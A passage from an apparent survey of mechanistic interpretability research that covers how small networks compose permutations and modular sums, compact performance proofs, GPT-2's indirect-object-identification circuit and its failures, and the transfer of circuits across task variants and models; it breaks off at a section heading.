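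A neuron can use cosets to test whether xy sends item 1 to place 5, which happens exactly when y puts item 1 in the place that x moves to place 5. Suppose the neuron labels the five places 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. It takes the label of the place that x moves to place 5 and subtracts the label of the place where y puts item 1. If x moves place 1 to place 5 and y puts item 1 in place 2, the result is 4 − 2 = 2. Since this isn't zero, the network can lower the logits of all 24 candidate permutations that send item 1 to place 5. ReLU turns negative results into zero, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed. There are 25 combinations of an item and a place, and the answers for all of them together identify the permutation.

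S5 has 156 subgroups, few enough to try every one on every neuron. Stander and colleagues found that over 99% of neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, usually by a factor of more than a million. Removing the neurons that did not fit left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 networks.

The coset account also explains the 84.8%. The number of these cosets that xy and z share is the number of items they send to the same place, which is the standard trace plus one. A network that counts shared cosets will therefore produce logits that match the traces without multiplying any matrices. To decide between the accounts, Stander and colleagues altered the networks. The result they cited against matrix multiplication came from replacing ReLU with the absolute value. This should help if a neuron only has to distinguish zero from non-zero, while the matrix account gives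 no reason to expect an improvement. The loss fell by a factor of about five million.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, then ran the same tests on networks that add mod 53. Because 53 is prime, these networks have no exact cosets to work with. The results went the same way:

| Change to the network | Permutations (Stander and colleagues) | Addition mod 53 (Wu and colleagues) |
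|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% accuracy | 99.55% |
| Swap the tables for x and y | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one table | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Add noise with mean +1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 83.17% |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | loss falls from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³ | loss falls from 0.071 to 0.0045 |

A network without exact cosets passes every test, so passing is weak evidence that a network uses them, though failing would have been much more informative.

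### What both accounts left out

In the networks that Wu and colleagues trained on S5, the neurons had both of the reported properties. Each neuron was limited to one representation and was nearly constant on cosets. Wu and colleagues set out to describe how the neurons work together, which neither property determines.

For the standard representation, they found five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space, which every permutation shuffles among themselves. (With four items, the points are the corners of a tetrahedron.) In terms of items and places, the circuit has at least one neuron for each of the 25 combinations, and *all the neurons use the same five labels*. Up to a constant that is the same for every candidate, the logit of z is then

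−Σ ReLU(label of p − label of q)

with one term for each item. Here q is the place where y puts the item, and p is the place it would have to be in for x to move it to where z puts it. If z is correct, p and q are the same for every item and the penalty is zero. If z is wrong, they differ for at least two items. But the five p's are the same five places as the five q's in another order, so the differences between their labels add up to zero. As long as the labels are all different, at least one difference must be positive, and z gets a penalty. The smallest penalties go to answers that are off by a single swap, and the parity circuit pushes those down too, because a swap changes parity.

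The formula also explains the absolute-value test. The differences add up to zero, so the negative ones have the same total size as the positive ones, and taking absolute values doubles every penalty. This makes a network that is already right more confident, whether or not its neurons detect cosets.

The coset account lacked shared labels. If each neuron had its own labels, the differences would not have to cancel, and a wrong answer could go unpenalised. The new account may also explain why the standard representation is more common than its parity-multiplied version. That version needs at least ten points, and so 100 neurons, whereas the standard representation needs five points and 25 neurons. The six-dimensional representation, which none of Chughtai and colleagues' 50 networks learned, needs 400 neurons.

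### Testing an explanation by proving something with it

Both earlier groups had supported their accounts with ablations, so Wu and colleagues wanted a stricter test. They took one from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), which is to prove that a network gets at least a certain share of inputs right. Running the network on every input gives the exact share, but takes a long time and requires no understanding. Someone who knows how the network works should be able to skip most of the inputs. The proof must allow for the worst possible behaviour from anything the explanation leaves out, so a poor explanation gives a low guarantee or none.

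Gross and colleagues tried this on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers. Checking every input gave an average accuracy of 99.92%. A proof that used part of their explanation guaranteed at least 95.31%, with about four million times less computation. Proofs that relied on the whole explanation needed even less computation, but the best kind guaranteed only about 70%, because the explanation did not describe the networks exactly.

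For permutations, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that builds an idealised network in which their account holds exactly. The program calculates the right answer's lead over the runner-up in that network. One input pair is enough, since the shared labels make the lead the same for every pair. It then calculates an upper limit on how far the real network's logits can be from the idealised ones. Wherever the lead is larger than this limit, the real network must be right. A false explanation can't produce a false guarantee, because the program measures the distance to the real network whatever explanation it is given.

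The program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks trained on S5. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking all 14,400 input pairs, though this doesn't count the time spent finding the explanation. A similar program based on cosets could not guarantee accuracy above 0% for any network. Wu and colleagues could not write such a program for the matrix account, because it does not specify how the neurons multiply. They concede that a low guarantee is weak evidence against an explanation, because their worst-case assumptions about the coset account may have been more pessimistic than necessary.

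### The other 55 networks

The networks without a good guarantee still get nearly every answer right, but the reason is in doubt. Wu and colleagues found that 45 of the 100 networks visibly depart from their account (by coincidence, the same number as have a good guarantee). In some of these, the labels vary from neuron to neuron. Such networks have a higher loss and larger weights, so training may have left them stuck at a worse solution. In others, some of the 25 combinations are missing, and Wu and colleagues speculate that these networks approximate the full sum, much as the neurons Yip and colleagues studied approximate an integral. The guarantees for the 45 networks that depart from the account average zero. The remaining ten or so seem to fit the account but are too far from the idealised version for a guarantee of 95%.

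The 100 networks had the same design and training data and differed only in seed. Someone who had studied just one of them could have explained it correctly and then found that the explanation failed for almost half of the rest. S5 is also a favourable case, since 48% of the networks trained on permutations of four items departed from the account, as did 78% of those trained on the even permutations of five.

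Later theory explains some of this pattern, though it does not raise the 45%. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* that, for any finite group, training drives each neuron to a single representation (or a matching pair of them). The proof is for a simplified network that squares its inputs instead of using ReLU, trains on every pair and starts with very small outputs. For groups in which order doesn't matter, they also extend an earlier result for modular addition, under further assumptions, showing that each neuron ends up with the representation that starts strongest in it. As weak universality predicts, the task determines what kind of neuron can form, and the seed determines which ones do. But the theorem describes individual neurons, and Wu and colleagues' 45 exceptions differ in how the neurons combine.

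Even the tendency to learn low-dimensional representations may depend on the setup. In He and colleagues' very wide networks, representations of higher dimension took up a larger share of the neurons, because the random initial weights contain more of them. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, points out that researchers still discover which representations a network uses only after training it.

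Compact proofs would be a useful check on circuits in larger models, but two obstacles remain. Gross and colleagues found that small unexplained errors in successive parts of a network quickly make the guarantee useless if one has to assume they combine in the worst possible way. Researchers have also had to write a new proof by hand for each model and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines, so far only in principle, a way to generate proofs from a crosscoder, a second network that breaks a model's activity down into features.

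## Indirect object identification: GPT-2's best-known circuit on new prompts and in other models

Researchers can check an explanation of the small networks in the last two sections against every possible input, but a language model accepts any text, so they can test its circuits only on a sample of prompts. The circuit they have tested most is in GPT-2 small. It completes sentences in which one of two names appears twice, such as "When John and Mary went to the store ...". The model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object of the second clause, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI).

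In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) built their prompts from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these prompts, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, and the logit difference averaged 3.56.

### From the repeated name to the answer

Wang and colleagues proposed that the model finds the names in the sentence, removes any name that occurs twice, and outputs the name that is left. They attributed this process to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. They found these heads with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes a head's output only on its direct routes to a chosen later part of the model, and so shows which heads directly affect which others.

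The circuit first detects that "John" occurs twice. At the second "John", three duplicate-token heads attend back to the first one. Four induction heads detect the repetition indirectly. Two previous-token heads have already copied information about the first "John" onto the next word (here "and"), and the induction heads attend to that word. Both groups mainly pass on the position of the first "John". When Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' output with output from prompts that had a different repeated name in the same places, the logit difference hardly changed, but it dropped sharply when they altered the position information.

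Next, at the last word of the prompt, four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) attend to the second "John" and pick up this information. Their output makes later heads attend less to John. It carries both the name and the position of John's first mention, and the position has the larger effect.

Finally, three name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy that name to the output. To check that they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

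The circuit's remaining heads are two negative name movers and eight backup name movers. The negative name movers lower the logit of the name they attend to, which Wang and colleagues speculate may protect the model from being confidently wrong. When the researchers ablated all three name movers at once, the backup name movers took over, so the logit difference fell by only 5%.

The circuit explains only what the attention heads contribute, which leaves out a large part of the computation. Wang and colleagues kept every MLP block running, and the model can't do the task at all without the blocks after the first layer.

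### The original tests

To test the circuit, they set all the other heads to their average output on prompts with three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". These averages preserve the grammar but not the fact that a name recurs. The circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference. (This is a plain ratio of circuit to model, without the correction for an empty circuit in the formula given earlier.)

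They also tested whether ablating the same heads in the circuit and the full model would leave the two with similar logit differences. The logit differences stayed close for random sets of heads and for whole types of head. But a search for the sets that would separate them most found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference, so the circuit was already incomplete by this test.

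Wang and colleagues then used the circuit to predict where the model would fail. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating Mary's name as well should cause errors, so they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt. The model gave John a higher probability than Mary in 23.4% of these prompts, against 0.4% when the extra sentence mentioned John instead. This supports the role of duplicate detection. But an algorithm that removes every repeated name would have no name left to output when both are repeated, and the model still gave Mary the higher probability in about three quarters of those prompts.

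### Repeating both names

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran both the model and the circuit on prompts like these. Their DoubleIO prompts mention Mary twice by adding "Mary was happy" after the opening clause, and their TripleIO prompts add a third mention ("Mary sat on a bench").

| Prompt | Circuit's logit difference | Model's logit difference | Faithfulness (circuit ÷ model) |
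|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.119 | 3.484 | 0.895 |
| DoubleIO | 2.722 | 2.118 | 1.285 |
| TripleIO | 3.174 | 1.227 | 2.586 |

Nainani and colleagues estimate that the model succeeds on about 89% of DoubleIO prompts. They calculate this from the average logit difference instead of counting correct answers. A difference of 2.118 gives Mary odds of roughly 8 to 1 over John. The share of correct answers could well be lower, as it was in Wang and colleagues' count on similar prompts. Either way, the model does much better than it could by following the algorithm, and the circuit does even better than the model.

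The circuit's success comes from the way researchers test it. Wang and colleagues specified their circuit by head and by position. The duplicate-token and induction heads belong to it only at the second "John", because no other name recurs in the original prompts. To test the circuit, researchers replace everything outside it with averages, including whatever these same heads compute at the second "Mary" in prompts that repeat both names.

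Nainani and colleagues traced the effects of the ablation layer by layer. Duplicate-token head 3.0 (layer 3, head 0, counting from zero) responds about equally to the two repeated names in the full model, but more strongly to John's in the circuit. Induction heads 5.5 and 5.9 shift in the same direction. S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the full model, but more than twice as much to "John" in the circuit. The name movers therefore copy Mary rather than John. In effect, the ablation removes the information that Mary's name is repeated, so the circuit treats the new prompt like the old one. Nainani and colleagues call this S2 hacking, after their label for the second "John".

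They then looked for circuits that do match the model on these prompts. For DoubleIO, they restored ten connections that carry information from the second "Mary" to the duplicate-token and previous-token heads. This lowered the circuit's logit difference to 1.621, or 0.77 of the model's. For TripleIO, restoring twenty connections brought it to 0.79 of the model's. Both new circuits contain all 26 of the original heads, and the original 110 connections make up 92% of the connections in the first and 85% in the second. Nainani and colleagues conclude that the original circuit generalises surprisingly well.

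The overlap figures are less impressive than they look, because the researchers started from the original circuit and only added to it, so no head or connection could have dropped out. Their new path-patching search over all the model's heads provides better evidence, since the same name movers and S-inhibition heads again had the largest effects. GPT-2 therefore does seem to use the same heads on the new prompts. But it could use them to carry out a different algorithm, and researchers have also found much of this circuit used in a different task, which a later section covers.

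The three-step algorithm did not generalise, because it has no rule for choosing between two repeated names and the model does choose one. The circuit as originally specified failed in the opposite direction, by outperforming the model it was supposed to explain. The list of heads and most of their individual roles did carry over.

Researchers only partly understand how GPT-2 chooses Mary. Previous-token head 2.2 attends mostly to whichever name came first, and both the model and the DoubleIO circuit do better when that name is Mary. This explains why the order matters, but not why the model favours Mary overall. S-inhibition heads 7.3 and 7.9 may be responsible, because they attend mainly to the second "John" even in the full model. They might favour the most recent repetition, which is always "John" in these prompts.

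### How the ablation sets the score

S2 hacking is an extreme example of a problem that also affects the original prompts. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit on the same task with several reasonable kinds of ablation. When they ablated individual connections instead of whole heads, and kept to the positions that Wang and colleagues specified, the median score rose well above 100%. They find this worrying because that method matches the original hypothesis best. Scores fell when they ablated at every position, and tended to fall when they replaced the averages with activity from a single other prompt. Some combinations gave scores below 0%, meaning the circuit preferred the wrong name. If Wang and colleagues had used one of these methods, they might have found a different circuit.

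The score also depends on the order of averaging. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then took the ratio of the circuit's average to the model's. Taking the ratio for each prompt and then averaging gives a much higher score. The per-prompt ratios also show that the circuit often fails to match the model on a given sentence, even though it matches on average. The middle half of the ratios can span 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reach tens of thousands of per cent, which can happen when the model's own logit difference is close to zero.

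Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation helps define the task, so no one ablation is the right one. Replacing activity with its average over prompts with three names preserves whatever makes the model output *some* name at this point, so the circuit only has to choose which one. Setting activity to zero removes that too, so the circuit would also have to include the parts that make the model output a name. This circuit's 87% and a score from another paper may therefore measure performance on different tasks.

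### Ordinary sentences on which the circuit fails

An average can also hide a group of prompts that the circuit gets wrong. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for the worst cases among ordinary IOI sentences. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the circuit's predictions were from the model's. It is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. If the model were certain of a word, a divergence of 0.59 would mean that the circuit gave that word a probability of 55%, and a divergence of 7 would mean less than 0.1%.

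They replaced activity in the rest of the model with activity from a second prompt. In their main test, this prompt could have a different place and object, and the divergence averaged 5.15 over a million pairs of prompts. This test is harsh because the second prompt brings in irrelevant material, although places and objects shouldn't matter under the three-step algorithm. When the two prompts differed only in their names, as in the original work on the task, the average was 0.59. Even then, the circuit did badly in the worst cases, and in all ten of those listed it repeated the subject. For a prompt about Stephen and Jacob that ends "Jacob gave a necklace to", the model predicted Stephen, but the circuit confidently predicted Jacob. By contrast, under the matched test, the divergence never exceeded 0.60 for a circuit in the same model that chooses a later year ("The war lasted from the year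 1732 to 17").

Many of the failures involve kisses and necklaces. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit are inactive in most contexts but become active for romantic objects. Their prompts contained only eight objects, so the romantic theme could be a coincidence. The circuit also did badly on some combinations of other objects and places.

Later work supports the broader idea that the object matters. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) examined the prompts that GPT-2 small gets wrong, which are fewer than 1% of the total. With mean ablation, the circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. Because there were only two names to choose from, the circuit answered the rest of those prompts correctly, again doing the task better than the model.

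To find what was missing, Zhang and colleagues searched 3,574 combinations of heads and positions outside the circuit and added 63 of them. On 26,000 new prompts, these additions raised agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered agreement on correct answers by only 0.41 percentage points. Random additions with the same structure reached at most 41% agreement on errors. The enlarged circuit reproduced 137 errors that the original had missed. In 120 of these, the altered signal from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers was enough to make the original circuit choose the wrong name.

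Part of that signal came from the object. Zhang and colleagues replaced what the added heads read at the object's position with what those heads would have read from the word "snack". The circuit then gave the correct name in 107 of the 137 cases. So the object can affect which name the model suppresses, even though it plays no part in the three-step algorithm. These errors are rare enough that a circuit can fail to account for them and still get an excellent average score.

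### One circuit or several

Wang and colleagues averaged over two orders of the names, ABBA ("Mary and John … John … Mary") and BABA ("John and Mary … John … Mary"). Miller and colleagues found that the circuit's score was consistently higher on BABA prompts. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) uses sparse autoencoders to break GPT-2's activity down into features. It recovers the same types of head but also reports subtle differences in mechanism between the two orders.

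Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, studied this with a method that traces a separate circuit for each prompt. To explain why each head attends where it does, the method identifies the few directions in the residual stream, called signals, without which the attention would collapse. It then traces each signal back to the parts of the model that wrote it. This takes a single run of the model and no second prompt, so researchers avoid having to choose a second prompt arbitrarily, but they must still set a threshold for what counts as a collapse.

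They compared the circuits by how much their connections, and the signals those connections carry, overlapped. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly into two groups, ABBA and BABA, and the wording of the template made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size from another family, the circuits formed many smaller groups based on the wording. A researcher who tested only one type of variation could therefore find a stable circuit in one model and an unstable one in the other.

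Many of the signals in GPT-2 are the same for both name orders, but those that reach name mover 9.9 differ markedly. In BABA prompts, Mary is the second of the two names, and several heads mark her as, roughly, the second item in a parallel pair. Head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the end of the prompt, and head 9.9 attends to Mary because the two signals match. In ABBA prompts, Mary comes first, so head 9.9 relies instead on more general cues about parallel structure. Another language model generated these descriptions from examples of each signal. Only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 had descriptions that passed a statistical test, and Franco and colleagues call the interpretations suggestive.

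If they are right, "remove the repeated name" describes what two somewhat different computations have in common. Whether that makes one circuit or two depends on whether one counts heads or signals. Only a transfer test would show whether a circuit from one group fails on the other. (The next section discusses a 2026 test on seven variants of the IOI prompt.)

### The same task in other models

Wang and colleagues briefly examined GPT-2 medium, the next size up. As in the small model, only a few heads directly affected the output, but not all of them attended to the two names, so they may do something more complicated than copying.

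*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) studied the task in Pythia, a family of models whose developers published 154 training snapshots of each model. It followed models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters across 300 billion tokens of training text. Name-mover heads appeared in all of them after two to eight billion tokens, around the time the models learned the task.

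Some heads changed roles during training. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about four billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and performance on the task held steady. To see whether the algorithm had changed, Tigges and colleagues measured how much each step depended on the expected type of head, as a share of its dependence on all the heads that could affect it. The final step scored above 70% and the others generally above 50%, with no sudden shifts when individual heads changed roles. The measures were also high in the larger models.

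This is good evidence that a type of head can persist while the particular heads performing its function change. It is weaker evidence that the whole algorithm stays the same, because a score just above 50% does not rule out other contributions. The researchers also designed their measures around the algorithm they expected to find. Unlike the larger models, Pythia-160M had no duplicate-token heads. Pythia's copy-suppression heads, which lower the score of names already in the text, help the model by suppressing "John", whereas heads of this kind in GPT-2 work against the right answer. Tigges and colleagues warn that they studied a single family of models, and that harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms.

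Sun and Toneva's comparison, described earlier, also gives reason for caution, since it found little similarity between GPT-2 and Pythia on a task of this kind. The two families can have the same types of heads and still process the names differently, which fits Franco and colleagues' finding that their circuits vary with different aspects of the prompt.

Other replications change the language. *The Same But Different* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) translated the task into Chinese and compared the heads that BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model, used in each language. The frequency with which each head was active correlated at 0.72 between the English and Chinese versions, compared with 0.48 between English IOI and an unrelated English task. The 0.48 correlation suggests that some of the shared heads are useful for almost any task. The paper also compared GPT-2 small with a Chinese model that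 has the same architecture but was trained on entirely different text. Both models used the same main steps, but the Chinese model had no negative name movers. It instead had a copy-suppression head that took its input directly from the duplicate-token heads. The Chinese model preferred the right name in 84.5% of prompts, compared with 99.5% for GPT-2 small.

Franco and colleagues looked for finer differences in mGPT, another multilingual model, using English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. Its circuits grouped first by the order of the names and then by language. Most heads were the same throughout, but some signals were specific to one language. The more distantly related two languages were, the less their circuits overlapped (a correlation of 0.88), though four languages give only six pairs to compare. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) reports a similar mixture of shared and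 language-specific parts for a different task, subject–verb agreement, in 29 languages and five families of models. Circuits overlapped most between languages that require the same grammatical operation, and belonging to the same broad class of languages mattered less.

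## Variants of one task: when a different circuit means a different mechanism

When researchers change the prompts for a task, they often find a different circuit. The model may be doing the task in a different way, or the search may have found different parts of the same mechanism. Comparing the circuits' parts can't show which explanation is right. A good score on the original prompts can't either, because an explanation can fit the model almost perfectly on those prompts and fail on others.

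Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration of such a failure in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained two-layer transformers to predict which type of bracket closes next in strings of nested brackets, with 20 bracket types and up to ten levels of nesting. The first layer computes how deeply nested each position is, and the attention head in the second layer uses depth to find and attend to the latest unclosed bracket. To interpret this head, the researchers used a common simplification. They took the 32-dimensional vectors that determine where the head attends and kept only the few directions along which those vectors vary most. They then compared the simplified model's answers with the original's.

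With only four dimensions left, the simplified model agreed with the original on nearly 100% of predictions when the arrangement of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training. On new arrangements, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often gave different answers. The simplified vectors seem to have kept whether a depth was odd or even but lost some of the finer distinctions. Another simplification, which made the head attend only to its top-scoring bracket, matched the original except on strings nested more deeply than any in training. On those, the original scored 75% and the simplified model did slightly better.

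Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in four-layer models trained on Java code. When they simplified one copying head, 75% of predictions of repeated words stayed the same in Java, but as few as 61% did in programming languages the models had not seen. They found no such gap in more deeply nested Java. The models were small, and the researchers simplified one head at a time. They also used only training data to choose which directions to keep, so including unfamiliar inputs might have narrowed the gap.

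### One circuit for two tasks

Circuit searches depend on their prompts too. An attribution method scores every connection on every prompt and then averages the scores, which assumes that the model handles all the prompts in the same way. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, broke this assumption on purpose by mixing two tasks. One was addition ("10 + 50 ="). The other was entity binding, which means keeping track of what belongs with what. For example, a prompt puts some medicine in box D and a rose in box C, and the model has to name what box D contains. The researchers searched Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with eight billion parameters, and kept the top 5% of connections each time. The faithfulness scores were:

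| Prompts used in the search | Tested on addition | Tested on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition circuit and the entity-binding circuit are useless on each other's task, so the model evidently does the two tasks differently. Yet a single circuit found on prompts that mix the tasks scores well on both. Of its connections, 28% are in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. It is mostly the two circuits merged, but a researcher who saw only its faithfulness scores could mistake it for one mechanism.

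Rai and colleagues saw the same thing, to varying degrees, in all ten combinations of model and task pair they tried with this attribution method. With a cruder method, they saw it in seven of nine. One of the two exceptions was this pair of tasks, where the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition and 0.08 on entity binding. So a search on mixed prompts can merge two mechanisms, but it doesn't always.

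### Thirty-two variants of four tasks

Even a single task might contain several mechanisms. To test this, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks: seven of indirect object identification (IOI), 17 of entity binding, five of addition and three of completing a repeated sequence. The variants differ in how many items the model has to track, in wording or order, or in the kind of label (such as "Person X" instead of a name). They found a circuit for each variant in Llama, GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, leaving out tasks that a model could not do. Then they tested each circuit on variants that differed from its own in one respect.

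They counted a transfer as a failure if the borrowed circuit scored lower than the variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise. To estimate the noise, they drew two random resamples of the same 200 test prompts, compared one circuit's scores on them, and repeated this 2,000 times. They set the cut-off at the difference that only 5% of these comparisons exceeded, typically about 0.06.

Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, in one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. Some changes made almost no difference. Circuits transferred both ways for all nine pairs of sequence-completion variants, and the circuits for three phrasings of an addition question scored between 0.96 and 1.03 on one another's prompts.

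Entity binding gave some of the largest losses. In one set of prompts, Qwen reads a list of eight objects in eight boxes and has to name the object in one of them. On questions about the last box, the circuit for last-box questions scores 0.93 and the circuit for first-box questions only 0.27. Most of this loss comes at the end of the list, since the first-box circuit still scores 0.68 on questions about the seventh box. The last-box circuit scores 1.22 on first-box questions, where the first-box circuit scores 0.80, so the pair counts as transferring one way. Rai and colleagues suggest that the last-box mechanism may include the first-box mechanism, or that the two may partly overlap.

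This way of counting is lenient, because a score of 1.22 passes even though the circuit outperforms the model it should explain. In a more extreme case, Qwen's circuit for lists of eight objects scores 1.98 on lists of two, where the two-object circuit scores 1.11. If overshooting counted against a circuit as much as falling short, this pair would fail in both directions instead of one.

Transfer between the two name orders in IOI also worked in only one direction in GPT-2 small. The circuit for BABA prompts did nearly as well as the ABBA circuit on ABBA prompts, where the right answer is the first name, scoring 0.55 against 0.59. The ABBA circuit did much worse on BABA prompts, scoring 0.52 against the BABA circuit's 0.85. This fits Franco and colleagues' finding that the model handles the two orders somewhat differently. In Qwen, neither circuit lost more than 0.04 on the other order.

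### The seven pairs that failed both ways

Rai and colleagues regard the seven pairs that failed in both directions as their strongest evidence of different mechanisms. Each cell in the table below gives the borrowed circuit's score, followed by the score of the variant's own circuit in brackets.

| Model | Variants A and B | A's circuit on B | B's circuit on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | names, letters | 0.56 (0.83) | 0.60 (0.73) |
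| Llama | names, letters | 0.78 (0.92) | 0.79 (0.90) |
| Qwen | names, letters | 0.76 (0.84) | 0.66 (0.93) |
| Llama | three people, extra sentence | 0.91 (0.98) | 0.73 (0.98) |
| Llama | first box, last box | 0.52 (0.91) | 0.79 (0.97) |
| Qwen | third box, last box | 0.39 (0.93) | 0.96 (1.08) |
| Qwen | fourth box, last box | 0.63 (0.93) | 0.92 (0.98) |

Several of these failures are marginal in one direction. On fourth-box questions in Qwen, the last-box circuit falls short by 5.9 points, just over the cut-off of 5.3. On third-box questions, the same circuit scores 0.96 and fails only because the third-box circuit overshoots to 1.08, although 0.96 is closer to the model's performance. Two more pairs (names and letters in Qwen, three people and extra sentence in Llama) exceed the cut-off by two points or less in one direction.

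The noise estimate also ignores how much the circuit would change if the search were rerun on new prompts, because it resamples the test prompts but keeps the circuit fixed. That could matter for names and letters in GPT-2 small. The names circuit in the table came from prompts in both orders and scores 0.56 on letters, but the circuit from names in BABA order alone scores 0.77, much closer to the letters circuit's 0.83. The firmest cases are therefore the two Llama comparisons, between names and letters and between the first box and the last. Even there, the borrowed circuits recover between 52% and 79% of the model's behaviour, far more than the addition circuit recovers on entity binding, so the mechanisms probably have a good deal in common.

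### Sorting the prompts before the search

As a remedy, Rai and colleagues propose sorting the prompts into groups first and then finding a circuit for each group. They score every connection on each prompt separately and record which connections account for 99% of the total. A standard clustering algorithm then groups prompts with similar sets of connections, without using task or variant labels.

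This worked well on mixtures of different tasks, where every group in all three models contained prompts from only one task. It also largely separated the variants in the seven pairs above. All of the IOI prompts and 87–99% of the entity-binding prompts ended up in a group dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random groups. The groups' circuits separated the variants less clearly. Different circuits clearly covered different variants in four of the seven pairs and weakly in a fifth, while random groups produced such a split in two. For the other 129 pairs, the method did not consistently beat random grouping.

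The researchers also had to specify how many variants each task mixture contained. When the algorithm set the number automatically, it typically split two or three variants into ten groups. A more basic worry is that the method sorts prompts by which connections score highly, and these can differ between two prompts that the model handles in the same way.

### Rare words, common words and 75 circuits

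Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, show that circuits can differ in this way without differing in what they do. In their task, the model reads five random words, a sixth word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and has to predict the sixth. The rule is the same whether the words are rare or common. They sorted words into four bands by frequency in the training text of the Pythia models, matched the bands for word length, and added a control set drawn from all four. To find a circuit, their search method tries removing one connection at a time and discards those that barely affect the output. They ran this search on three samples from each of the five sets, in five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 75 circuits.

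The circuits looked specialised. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words were bigger than circuits for common words. In all five models, circuits from the same frequency band overlapped more than circuits from different bands, by a small but statistically reliable 0.013 to 0.032. In Pythia-1.4b, only about 27% of a circuit's connections appeared in the circuits for all five sets of words.

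To test whether these differences mattered, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections common to all five bands' circuits and added those found only in one band's circuit. If the added connections did something specific to that band, they should mainly improve accuracy on that band. In Pythia-1.4b, they raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on their own band and by 73 on the others. Across the five models, the gain on the other bands was 81–97% as large as the gain on the connections' own band. The connections found in at least three of the five circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model with more than 70 million parameters.

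They also tested the models without using the circuits. They replaced the activity at the last position with activity from a prompt in another band and checked whether the model then gave the other prompt's answer. The four larger models did so at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

Much of the variation between circuits seems to come from the search used to find them. When the researchers repeated the search in Pythia-1.4b with new words from the same band, only 21–27% of the connections appeared in all three circuits, yet each circuit worked about equally well on the other samples. They think this is because several connections can often do the same job, and small differences between prompts determine which ones the search keeps.

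### Keeping whole components or single connections

The 99% figure depends on how many sets of words a connection must appear in. Connections that appear in all five sets recover only 14% of the circuit's accuracy in Pythia-1.4b and 71% in the smallest model. This would be easy to miss with the usual way of testing circuits, which Bayat Makou and colleagues call source-level evaluation.

Source-level evaluation keeps all of a component's outgoing connections if at least one of them is in the circuit. If a head feeds into 200 later components and the search selected two of those connections, source-level evaluation keeps all 200, while edge-level evaluation keeps only the two. For the connections common to all five sets in Pythia-1.4b, accuracy was about 12% at edge level and about 97% at source level, a gap of 85 percentage points. The gap was smaller in the other models, down to 22 points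 in the smallest.

A source-level score is a fair test of whether the listed components are enough, but it provides little evidence about the connections between them. Two circuits with quite different connections may contain nearly the same components. At source level they are then nearly the same circuit, so a transfer test between them is almost certain to succeed.

### Could the tests have missed a difference?

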